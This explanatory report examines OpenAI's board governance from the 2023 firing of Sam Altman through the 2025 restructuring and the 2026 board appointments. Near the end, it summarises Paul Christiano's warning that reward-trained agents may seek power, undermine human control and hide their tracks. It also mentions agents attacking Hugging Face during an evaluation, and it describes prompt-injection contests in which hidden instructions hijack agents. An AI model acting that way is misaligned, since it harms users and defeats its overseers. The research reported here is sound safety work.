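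Toner and McCauley both had ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked as a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruist causes, according to Clearer Thinking, a podcast that interviewed her in 2025. Khosla wrote about the board in general, but in practice his criticism fell on the two women, because Sutskever and D'Angelo, who had voted the same way, were not known as effective altruists.

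The main weakness of Khosla's ideological explanation is that it does not readily explain why Sutskever, who had spent years building OpenAI's models, took his complaints about Altman to the directors. Toner told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the dismissal was about trust, not AI safety. Khosla had a fair but narrower point, since shared beliefs can make a small group of directors too sure of one another's judgment. But Toner's former employer is not enough evidence that this happened.

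Attacks of this kind can also lower a director's standing with employees, reporters and possible future colleagues, even if they don't persuade the directors themselves. They are particularly hard to answer for a director who must keep the real reasons for a decision confidential.

### The lawyer's warning

Toner personally received only one of the known threats. She told the Wall Street Journal that a lawyer for OpenAI, whom she did not name, had said that the company might collapse because of the board's decision, and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign immediately. She called this an "intimidation tactic". The lawyer's argument applied equally to the other directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, though Toner was describing what the lawyer said to her.

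Toner answered that even the company's collapse might be consistent with the mission. According to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*, she reasoned that the commercial arm was not "by definition" necessary for the nonprofit to achieve that mission. In their letter, the staff quoted a version of her remark about collapse as evidence that the board was unfit to oversee OpenAI.

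Her answer was correct about a nonprofit director's duties. A charity can close a subsidiary, or let it fail, if keeping it running would harm the charity's purpose. But it was a poor thing to tell people whose jobs were at risk, and it didn't address what would happen after a collapse. OpenAI's researchers would have gone to Microsoft, which had no nonprofit in charge of it, and the mission might have been worse off. The directors needed a reason to think that outcome was better than taking Altman back, and they never gave one publicly.

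Directors can breach their duty of care by ignoring an obvious danger to the organisation, and the lawyer may have been doing their job by warning Toner of this. But if her account is accurate, the lawyer also told her that only her immediate resignation would satisfy the law, which was closer to a demand than to advice. The danger came from the board's decision, and Toner could have helped to reconsider it while remaining a director. OpenAI's side of the conversation is not public, and nobody else has confirmed exactly what the lawyer said.

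### Who left and who stayed

The board agreed to Altman's return four days after dismissing him. Altman testified in 2026 that he had set conditions for coming back. According to The Mendocino Voice, a key condition was that a new board replace the old one, and that it be "stable" and "would work with me".

| Person | Before the crisis | After the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Director | Resigned |
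| Tasha McCauley | Director | Resigned |
| Ilya Sutskever | Director and chief scientist | Left the board, stayed at the company until May 2024 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Director | Stayed on the board |
| Sam Altman | Director and chief executive | Chief executive again, without a board seat until March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | Chair and president | President again, without a board seat |
| Bret Taylor | None | Joined as chair |
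| Lawrence Summers | None | Joined as a director |

Some reports say that Toner resigned, and others say that Altman's return forced her out. Both are fair, because she gave up her seat herself but did so as part of a deal in which Altman had made the old directors' departure a condition.

The directors who left won some concessions. D'Angelo stayed, Altman did not immediately get his board seat back, and the new board would have an outside firm investigate what had happened. The outgoing directors had wanted the investigation because they believed a neutral person examining the evidence would see why they had acted.

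The board's main job was to supervise Altman and, if necessary, replace him. He understandably wanted a board that would work with him, since no company can run for long while its directors and chief executive are fighting. But letting him help choose his own supervisors reversed the relationship, however honest the new directors were.

The staff letter and Microsoft's offer together probably mattered more than any other pressure. They were the only threat that could have left the company with almost no staff within days, and they had already brought Sutskever over to Altman's side. The directors have not said publicly how they weighed this threat against the other pressures.

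### The WilmerHale review

The new board hired WilmerHale, a large American law firm, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings on 8 March 2024. The firm had interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In the summary, OpenAI reported these conclusions:

- The old board had the authority to dismiss Altman and acted within its discretion.
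- Altman's conduct did not require the board to remove him.
- The cause was a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, and not a concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.
- The board acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond to its concerns.

24 Канал's *Удар від своїх*, a Ukrainian news article, gives much the same account of the findings in brief.

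Altman's supporters could say that an outside firm had looked at everything and found no reason he had to go, while the former directors could say that the same firm had confirmed their right to dismiss him and agreed that the problem was trust. The directors deserved the criticism of their haste. They hurried because they feared Altman would act against them if he found out they meant to dismiss him, but that fear explains their secrecy better than their lack of a plan for the following week.

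The second finding is weaker than it looks, because very little that a chief executive does *requires* dismissal, and boards often dismiss people for conduct that merely justifies it. OpenAI's summary also did not address the individual accusations, such as whether Altman had misrepresented McCauley's view of Toner to Sutskever. Readers could not tell from the summary whether the board had good reasons for losing trust in Altman.

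Toner and McCauley issued a short joint statement the same day, saying they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable. According to The Decoder, they later complained that OpenAI had not explained how the review reached its conclusion or shared the report inside or outside the company. Later reporting said the firm never wrote a full report. If so, the employees, the former directors and any future board had no document to check. A written report might have had to stay confidential to protect witnesses, and companies sometimes avoid writing one because opponents can demand it in a lawsuit. OpenAI could still have published a fuller summary in either case.

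Another problem was that Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. A finding that he should have stayed dismissed would have undone that deal and reopened the crisis. This is a good reason to want to see the evidence, though it does not show that they influenced the outcome.

### The exchange in The Economist

Toner and McCauley made their fullest public argument in an essay in The Economist in late May 2024. They were no longer directors and had no duty to support the company in public, and they went much further than Toner had in her October 2023 paper. They argued that OpenAI had been a test of whether an AI company could govern itself, and that the test had failed because self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit. They wanted governments to regulate the industry.

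Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine a few days later and rejected the former directors' account of events.

Toner and McCauley wrote that senior leaders had privately told the board of a "toxic culture of lying" under Altman. Taylor and Summers replied that they had found him highly forthcoming during six months of almost daily contact with the company. Their account is useful evidence about those six months but reveals little about 2023, when different directors were dealing with him. A chief executive who has just been dismissed for a lack of candour also has good reason to be careful with the next board.

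In discussing why the board fired Altman, Taylor and Summers relied on WilmerHale's finding that concerns about AI safety had not made it necessary to replace him. But Toner had said since December 2023 that the issue was trust. She argued that the directors could not judge safety at all without accurate information from Altman. In an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, she said the board was not getting what it needed to make sure that the company did the right thing. Taylor and Summers were correct that no single dangerous product had led to the dismissal, but that did not address her argument about trust.

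Taylor and Summers had a better reply on ChatGPT. Toner said in her TED AI Show interview, released the same week, that the board had learned of the launch on Twitter. Taylor and Summers wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That makes it easier to understand why nobody thought to ask the board, but it does not answer Toner's complaint that nobody had told the board in advance.

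The two sides were closest on regulation, which Altman had asked the United States Senate for in May 2023. Toner and McCauley also cited the departure of senior safety staff after Altman's return as a bad sign. The other side could point out that the company had carried on without another crisis in the same months.

The essay had extra force because reporters had just revealed that OpenAI's exit contracts prevented former employees from criticising the company. Altman said he had not known about the clauses, though he had signed documents that allowed them, and OpenAI began removing them, according to The Decoder. The contracts worked because departing employees stood to lose their shares. OpenAI could not use that threat to silence an independent director without shares, which is one reason the public heard the board's version of events from Toner and McCauley well before it heard from most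 of the staff who had complained to them.

### The former directors at Musk's trial

Musk's lawsuit gave the former directors a different audience. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity he had funded into a profit-seeking company, and Microsoft of helping them. The central question was whether they had broken with the original mission and misled him, according to *Elon Musk's courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week* (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026). Musk wanted the court to remove Altman as chief executive, undo the company's restructuring and move up to $180 billion from the commercial company to the nonprofit, Mint reports in *The messy courtroom drama over AI's biggest breakup*. OpenAI answered that he had supported a commercial arm and was now trying to damage a competitor.

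Toner and McCauley were witnesses, and the outcome of the case did not depend on whether they had been right to dismiss Altman. Musk's lawyers wanted their testimony because the jury had to decide whether to believe Altman. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that the lawyers used testimony from Toner, Murati and Sutskever to attack Altman's credibility in cross-examination.

OpenAI's lawyers had reason to question Toner's independence in return, and did so most directly in October 2025, when they asked Sutskever about her paper and her links to people at Anthropic. Sutskever also testified about a proposal, discussed by the two companies in the days after Altman's dismissal, for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. He said he had strongly opposed the idea, and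 he remembered Toner as the director most in favour of it.

A few weeks after Toner praised a competitor in print, she was, by a colleague's account, open to letting that competitor run OpenAI. This is more awkward for her than anything in the paper, because a sceptic could think she had favoured the competitor all along.

A more innocent reading is possible. The board had just dismissed its chief executive, its staff were threatening to leave, and Anthropic's leaders knew OpenAI's technology because several had helped to build it. OpenAI had also promised in its charter to stop competing with another safety-minded project and start helping it if that project came close to building advanced AI first. That situation had not arisen, but the promise shows that OpenAI did not always regard helping a rival as disloyal. Sutskever was recalling a chaotic weekend from two years earlier, and he did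 not testify that Toner stood to gain from a merger. Her links to Anthropic are a reason to check her account against those of other witnesses. Murati and Sutskever, who did not have those links, gave similar testimony about Altman's candour.

When Altman testified on 12 May 2026, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman answered, "I think so." Molo then named four people who had testified that Altman lied, misled or deceived them: Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it. He would not accept that the board had dismissed him for lying, and described the episode as miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice.

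If he was unaware of the testimony, he could not have given a real answer to it. But a witness under hostile questioning gains little by disputing four people's accounts one by one, and any lawyer would probably have advised him against it. His description of the firing also matches the language of the WilmerHale summary, which left out who was responsible for the loss of trust.

Molo also asked Altman, by then chief executive of both the OpenAI Foundation and the commercial company it oversees, whether he could fire himself if he misbehaved. Altman resisted the question for some time and then said, "I have no present intent of doing so."

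### The verdict

The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Altman kept his job and OpenAI kept its new structure.

Musk clearly lost the case, but the jury did not pass judgment on the former directors. It did not have to decide whether Altman had misled the old board, whether the board had good reason to dismiss him, or whether Toner should have published her paper. It also did not rule on the methods that investors, staff and lawyers had used in November 2023. Jurors could have believed a witness Musk called and still rejected his claims.

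Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had deliberately kept the case narrow. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, according to AP's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney in trial over company's evolution* (2026). She added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day. The jury therefore did not consider whether OpenAI's products were safe, the subject the directors had wanted to oversee.

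The trial still helped explain the dispute. Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati had to answer questions under oath, and some claims that had circulated anonymously since 2023 now came from named people. Musk sued for his own reasons, but much of that testimony would not exist without his lawsuit.

### Toner's views since the trial

After losing her board seat, Toner kept publishing, became head of CSET and continued to comment on OpenAI. When the company paused training of its latest models in September 2026, she called it "a good decision on their part" in an NPR interview, *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), published by WBOI. She said the deeper problem was a race that also involved Anthropic, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta, and that there was no settled science for building such systems safely.

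Anthropic's inclusion on that list is somewhat relevant to what OpenAI's lawyers had suggested about her. She had stopped treating Anthropic as the one careful company, at least when she talked about competition.

Toner discussed the firing again in November 2026 with Nilay Patel on Decoder, a podcast from The Verge. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) has a detailed account in Spanish. Asked whether she would make the same decision again, she said that of course she would, and that the directors had known it would be painful. She also criticised parts of the AI safety community for underestimating how well society can adapt to dangerous capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with Khosla's picture of a director following a creed.

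Patel asked whether Altman could be trusted. Toner said her position on that was clear, but that people would be in a bad situation if their hopes for the future depended on any one person being trustworthy. She wanted different structures that involved more people and points of view in the decisions. Altman had made a similar point about Musk in May, when he told the jury that OpenAI's founders did not want any one person to control advanced AI, however good that person's intentions.

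## OpenAI's board rules since 2024

When OpenAI's new board announced the WilmerHale findings in March 2024, it also adopted corporate governance guidelines, strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower line for employees and contractors. The board did not say in the announcement whether a director may publish criticism of the company, the question Toner's paper had raised a few months earlier.

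Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's directors need permission to publish or have to show colleagues a draft. The full texts of the company's conflict-of-interest policy and 2024 guidelines might address this. However, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who opposed OpenAI's later restructuring, found that OpenAI had not disclosed the details of the policy, and no public copy of the guidelines is known.

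The nonprofit's first bylaws give some idea of what a conflict policy usually covers. They took effect in January 2016 and appear in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's registry of charities. Their conflicts section covers contracts between OpenAI and its directors, or between OpenAI and organisations that the directors help run or have a financial interest in. Toner's research paper would not have fallen under those rules because it wasn't a contract. The stronger policy may also cover outside jobs or links to competitors. Altman had already cited a conflict of interest when he suggested in April 2023 that D'Angelo leave the board, so a chief executive could probably use this policy against a critic more easily than the other two changes.

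The whistleblower line is for staff. It could help directors indirectly by giving them information that managers leave out, but it is unclear which directors, if any, see the reports.

OpenAI does have rules for other people who handle its information, such as the policies it cited when it fired three safety employees in 2026. According to KJZZ, one of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that OpenAI told him on his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of its intellectual property. In November 2026 OpenAI also published protocols for four outside research groups that now assess its models from inside the company. The protocols, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, address publication and disclosure periods.

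No comparable public rule is known to exist for directors. A written rule might require directors to get approval before publishing. But researchers would know what to expect before they accepted a board seat, and colleagues would find it harder to object to a paper merely because they disliked it.

### The restructuring of October 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation under the renamed OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the nonprofit has always controlled the commercial side, though the company's first restructuring plan would have ended that control.

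Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024, and OpenAI dropped its original plan after she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed it to. A year after the review began, both agreed not to object to a revised plan, on conditions that appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025).

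The Foundation received about 26% of the commercial company, a stake worth roughly $130 billion at the time, according to KPBS (2025). Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest. A 26% stake would not normally let a shareholder choose the whole board, so the Foundation's control depends on a special class of shares called Class N. As long as the Foundation holds these shares, its board alone can appoint the commercial company's directors, and it can also remove them. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give the shares up.

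The commercial company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its governance guidelines or public purpose, or to create other shares that carry a vote on directors. Managers therefore could not add a rule against public criticism to the guidelines without that approval. The requirement does not cover the Foundation's rules for its own directors.

Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports an analysis by David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk. He found that under the new structure, dismissing the chief executive takes two-thirds of the commercial company's non-employee directors, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough.

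That rule would have helped Altman's opponents on the small board of 2023, because any two of the three independent directors could have dismissed him without Sutskever. It requires more votes on a larger board. In October 2026 the Foundation had 11 directors, and all but Kolter and Christiano also sat on the commercial board. If those nine make up the whole commercial board, eight of them are not employees, and six of those eight would have to vote for dismissal.

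Kolter and Christiano would have no vote in that decision. They could still vote on the Foundation's board to replace commercial directors who refused to act, though this would be slower. If a simple majority is enough, replacing those directors would take six of the board's 11 votes, and Kolter and Christiano could cast two of them. Removing one critic from the Foundation's board could therefore still affect whether anyone can dismiss the chief executive, as it could have in 2023.

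### What the Safety and Security Committee can do

The committee's main powers are in clauses 8 to 11 of the California memorandum. Jennings obtained much the same terms in Delaware.

Under **Clause 8**, the commercial company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security issues, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests. Directors of a public benefit corporation would usually have to weigh both. The same limit applies to the committee's decisions, so a member who voted to delay a model would not have to answer a complaint about lost revenue. The clause is less help to someone who writes a paper, because publishing is not clearly a safety decision. OpenAI has also not publicly explained what it counts as a safety or security issue, according to Not For Private Gain.

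Under **Clause 9**, the committee oversees safety and security practices in the development and deployment of models, at the Foundation and the companies it controls. The Foundation and the commercial company also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. The California attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract.

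**Clause 10** lets the committee's chair attend every meeting of the commercial board and its committees. The chair also receives all the information that board regularly receives, plus any additional information it is given about AI safety and security.

This right would not have helped the 2023 directors, who complained about what Altman had not told the board. A chair who receives whatever the board receives will still miss what managers keep from it. The memorandum also guarantees the right to no committee member except the chair, although Christiano attends commercial board meetings as an observer too.

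The same clause bars the chair from being a director of the commercial company, so Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board. The memorandum gives no reason, but Jennings had said she wanted to stop the company's financial interests from diluting its safety mission. A person on both boards has duties to shareholders on most subjects and to the mission alone on safety. Kolter doesn't have to switch between the two, but he has no vote on the commercial company's budget, strategy or chief executive.

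Clause 11 lets the committee require OpenAI to take measures that reduce a model's risk, "up to and including halting the release", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee therefore does not have to show that anyone broke a rule.

The only stoppage the memorandum explicitly mentions is halting a release, not stopping a training run or an internal test. This matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an internal evaluation. The committee could still argue that pausing such work is a risk-reducing measure, and clause 9 gives it oversight of development.

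There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. At the Musk trial in May 2026, Kolter testified that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, that its requests for more data had held up others, and that it had met no pushback. He is the person best placed to know, but he did not say which models the committee delayed or why in the passages that Not For Private Gain quotes. His description would fit either a week's delay to finish paperwork or a long dispute over a dangerous model. It is also not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the security failures that led up to the Hugging Face attack.

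The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that the Foundation has staff assigned to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the commercial company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a grant-making organisation. That description fits poorly with the nonprofit committee's power to stop a product launch, but he had been asked about research staff and may not have been describing the committee's role.

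### The chief executive's ordinary decision

OpenAI first assesses most releases under a different set of rules, the Preparedness Framework, which is its policy for judging whether a model is too dangerous to release. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Stokel-Walker explains that the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision.

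How this fits with the committee's approval right is unclear. The right could mean that the committee must agree to every release, or only that it may object. Kolter testified that some of the committee's questions came before a "final review", which suggests that it looks at models before release. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, though it had announced in August that it would. The framework therefore did not mention the two separate organisations or the committee's power to halt a release.

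A committee member who thinks a planned release is reckless can try to persuade the others to delay it, an option Toner lacked. A chief executive could therefore raise a stronger objection to a critical paper than Altman could in 2023, by asking why the director hadn't used the committee first. That would be a reasonable question about an upcoming release, but it wouldn't apply to a paper like Toner's, which assessed past launches.

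### The 2023 dispute under the present rules

A Foundation director who published a similar paper today could rely on a clearer text about loyalty than Toner had. Clause 5 of the California memorandum states that Foundation directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public it serves, and does not include investors in that list.

Colleagues could probably still remove a director who published criticism of the company. Under the 2016 bylaws, the nonprofit's directors were its only members, and only members could remove a director, "with or without cause". Directors also stood for election every year, so colleagues could have chosen somebody else then. Members could act by written consent, without advance notice or a meeting at which the critic could respond.

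The current bylaws do not appear to be public, so it is not known how much of this still applies. OpenAI must have amended at least the limit on board size, because the 2016 bylaws allowed no more than seven directors and the board later had nine and now has 11.

If a simple majority is still enough, six of the 11 directors could remove a critic. Gathering votes through a few private conversations is harder with a board of that size than it was in 2023. But Altman and the eight directors who serve with him on the commercial board have more than enough votes to remove Kolter or Christiano.

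The attorneys general required the Foundation to have at least two directors who are not on the commercial board, but they did not restrict the board's power to remove any particular director. If the board removed Christiano, it would presumably have to appoint another director from outside the commercial board, who might be less inclined to publish.

Nor does the California memorandum clearly require OpenAI to tell the state about a removal. The duty to give notice covers major changes to the structure:

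| Possible step against a critic | Must OpenAI give California advance notice? |
|---|---|
| Removing a Foundation director | Not stated |
| Replacing the chair of the Safety and Security Committee | Not stated |
| Materially reducing the committee's authority | Yes |
| Ending the Foundation's sole right to appoint commercial directors | Yes, at least 21 days |

Delaware's notice requirement probably offers about as much protection as California's. Not For Private Gain, which compares the two states' agreements, describes the two requirements as covering roughly the same short list. Jennings announced that OpenAI would tell her in advance about "significant changes in corporate governance". That phrase could cover removing a well-known safety researcher, but it was probably a summary of the list.

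Regulators would still learn of a removal, because it would make the news and because members of one of the Foundation's committees must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year. Bonta could then investigate whether the directors had acted for the mission or to protect the business, but by then the critic would already be off the board.

A removed director would lose access to information at once. Under the 2016 bylaws, a director who stayed could inspect the nonprofit's books for a purpose related to the job, but the commercial company keeps the records a safety researcher would most want to see. Clause 13 requires the company to give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision if they disagree about what is reasonable. That right belongs to the Foundation as a whole, so a critic would need other directors'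 support to use it.

Kolter has the strongest individual right to information, but only while he chairs the Safety and Security Committee. The 2016 bylaws let a majority of directors decide who joins or leaves a committee. If that rule is still in force, directors could take a critic off the committee without removing them from the board. This would attract less attention than removing them from the board, and would take away most of what made the seat useful to a safety researcher.

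### Shared directors and limited disclosure

The most common criticism of the new structure is that nearly the same people run both organisations. The Foundation is supposed to overrule the company when profit conflicts with the mission, but nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website critical of the company. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

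Some directors have other business ties to OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner, and D'Angelo has a personal stake in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website. Under the California memorandum, most of the commercial board's directors must be independent, but the board itself decides whether an outside relationship could compromise a director's judgment.

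These ties mean that if a director publishes something that hurts OpenAI's sales, the colleagues who decide whether that director stays on the board may have money or customers at stake. No vote on a critic is known to have taken place under the new structure, so there is no evidence that such interests have influenced one.

Sharing directors has a practical advantage because people who sit on both boards should at least hear the same briefings. The 2023 board struggled to find out what the company was doing. A fully separate Foundation board would know less than a shared one unless it had its own staff and stronger rights to information. OpenAI must also train shared directors every year on their duties to each organisation. The commercial company's compliance officer helps provide that training, which is slightly awkward because it covers how to put the mission ahead of private interests.

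Critics also object that they cannot see whether the safeguards work. By September 2026, no one had publicly confirmed that the commercial board had set up the committees of independent directors that the memorandum requires, or who sat on them. KPBS reports that OpenAI did not reply when CalMatters asked in October 2025 how the company would protect the Foundation's independence. Some secrecy is necessary because a safety committee may discuss weaknesses that attackers could exploit, but this does not justify withholding the rules on how directors join or leave the committee.

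Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen went further in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because, he said, there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That claim was too strong even then, since the nonprofit's board had dismissed Altman two years earlier, though only for four days. Kolter's later testimony about delayed models also counts against it.

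The main reply to the critics is that they won significant concessions. Opponents of the deal have themselves praised parts of it, which is better evidence than praise from OpenAI would be. The original plan would have left the nonprofit mostly giving out grants, with little say over the business. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the final terms a "substantial improvement" on that plan, while maintaining that the restructuring went against OpenAI's charitable mission. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign, saw two "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*: the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions and the committee's power to stop a release.

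However, OpenAI never carried out the original plan, so it is a low standard for comparison. A safety researcher on the nonprofit's board has more power in some respects than in October 2023 and less in others. The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and its chair has a written right to information. Toner had neither of these powers, but she could vote directly on whether Altman kept his job, which Kolter and Christiano apparently cannot do.

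## Paul Christiano's public warning on joining OpenAI's board in 2026

Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board on 9 September 2026 and published his warning the same day, whereas Toner was already a board member when she published her criticism. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's alignment research and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers.

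### What he warned about

Christiano warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and he thought the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce this risk enough. In a footnote he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He meant these figures to show roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and said he had no model that could produce precise ones.

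Christiano's argument begins with AI systems taking over AI research. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to automate all of this research within 18 months, while Christiano thought it could take from several months to several years. Automated researchers would then find better training methods, which would produce better automated researchers, and so on. He thinks this loop might overcome shortages of computing power and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If so, algorithms could improve more in six months than they have since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago. He believes this would lead to superintelligent AI.

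Christiano was also worried about how companies train AI agents. Companies reward agents for doing tasks well, and the agents learn to collect as much reward as they can. An agent might learn to seek power, undermine human control and cover its tracks if doing so brings more reward. He wrote that this had long seemed possible in theory and that recent incidents suggested the concern was not just theoretical. If companies build superintelligence without much better alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, which could kill most people.

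How far the warning criticises OpenAI is debatable, because Christiano wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its practices in particular. He also believed that an acceptable level of risk would require coordination within and between countries, so no company could reach it alone, and OpenAI might be no worse than its competitors. But he wrote that developers could do a lot on their own, including slowing down when necessary. He asked the rest of the world to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, which means his presence on the board is not evidence that the company is safe.

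### His roles at OpenAI and in government

Christiano has a vote on the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee but is only an observer on the commercial company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) wrongly reports that he joined both boards as a director.

Christiano also works for the American government, as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced AI models. The OpenAI Foundation announced that in this job he would recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal keeps him from using his public office to help OpenAI and from assessing a competitor's model while he helps govern OpenAI. It also deprives the government of his help with evaluating models, which was part of the work the Foundation cited when it appointed him.

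The recusals limit only his government work. The Foundation did not announce any matching limits on what he does at OpenAI.

### How people responded

The closest thing to an official response is the Foundation's announcement, which called Christiano "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate" and welcomed people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". It came out on the same day as his statement, so it probably wasn't a reply, but it shows that OpenAI knew roughly what he thought when it appointed him. It is not known whether anyone at the company read the statement in advance.

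Some of his concerns were also close to those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In a passage that Willison (2026) posted two days earlier, Pachocki wrote that the need to build defensive AI must not become "an excuse for recklessness". Christiano linked to Pachocki's post and said he agreed with its concern about AI systems rapidly improving themselves. Pachocki did not go as far as Christiano in that passage, and he also gave the case for training smarter models quickly. Still, an executive who wanted to reprimand Christiano would have had to explain why the chief scientist could publish something similar.

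Axios quoted Taylor's praise and a hopeful remark from Christiano, but not his sentence about OpenAI. Raj's article for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, led with the criticism. It included his disclaimer, but the headline turned a claim about the whole industry into a claim about OpenAI. Altman had complained in 2023 that any criticism from a director carries a lot of weight, and this headline suggests he was right about that, even if his response to Toner was wrong.

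As of December 2026, no hostile response from politicians or from OpenAI's executives or investors was publicly known. No later essay or paper by Christiano criticizing OpenAI was known either, although he repeated his general warning in his Toronto lecture in November.

A few months without a public quarrel is weak evidence that Christiano has faced no pressure. Altman complained to Toner by email and allegedly lobbied her colleagues in private, and the public learned of this only when reporters looked into his dismissal. The directors' sworn accounts became public about two years later. Attacking Christiano just after welcoming him would also have embarrassed OpenAI when it needed to reassure people about its safety. If managers had started leaving things out of his briefings, outsiders would not know, and Christiano might not notice for some time.

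OpenAI also had less reason to disagree with Christiano as the autumn went on. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, the company said it was slowing releases, and had paused some training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. That is close to what Christiano had asked developers to do. He should not get the credit, because OpenAI said it had been strengthening its safeguards since the attack on Hugging Face in July, before he joined. The company also wrote only that the committee "may" oversee its decisions on whether a model's protections are sufficient, so it is unclear how often Christiano and his colleagues are involved.

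### Zico Kolter's research on breaking AI models

Kolter, who chairs the committee, has kept publishing research on how AI systems fail. He co-wrote a March 2026 paper on a public contest to attack AI agents. The paper lists his affiliation as Gray Swan AI, a company that runs such contests.

The contestants used indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The agent then follows those instructions while working for a user, who doesn't notice. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts worked, and every model failed at least once. Failure rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

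An earlier Gray Swan contest shows more about OpenAI's own models. It took place in March and April 2025, when Kolter was already on OpenAI's board. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models from eight companies, including OpenAI, to break their rules. They succeeded with every model in every kind of task. When the researchers later reused the best attacks, most models broke nearly all the rules tested within 10 to 100 tries.

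Anthropic's models were also the hardest to break in that contest. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to break. OpenAI's o3-mini was among the models most vulnerable to attacks that contestants designed for other models. A business choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic would probably learn more from these results than from Toner's page on ChatGPT.

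There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI objected to either paper, and OpenAI co-sponsored the 2025 contest. An AI company has good reason to want friendly researchers to find its weaknesses before criminals do. OpenAI had also appointed Kolter partly for this kind of work, so it had little reason to object when he continued it.

Neither paper is published criticism in the sense used here, because reporting a model's failure rate is not the same as accusing its maker of acting badly. But a researcher could easily go on to ask why OpenAI released a model that people could break so often. If Kolter asked that, he would be questioning a decision that his own committee oversees.

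OpenAI's lawyers suggested that Toner's links to Anthropic had biased her against OpenAI. The worry about Kolter is that he might be too lenient with OpenAI, because Gray Swan benefits from OpenAI's cooperation and sponsorship. The amounts may be small, since the 2025 contest offered $171,800 in prizes and had several sponsors, but OpenAI's share is not public. The rule that keeps Kolter off the commercial company's board frees him from duties to its shareholders but does not cover his work for an outside company. The Foundation published recusal terms for Christiano's government job, but there is no known public account of when Kolter recuses himself.

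### How the cases differ from Toner's

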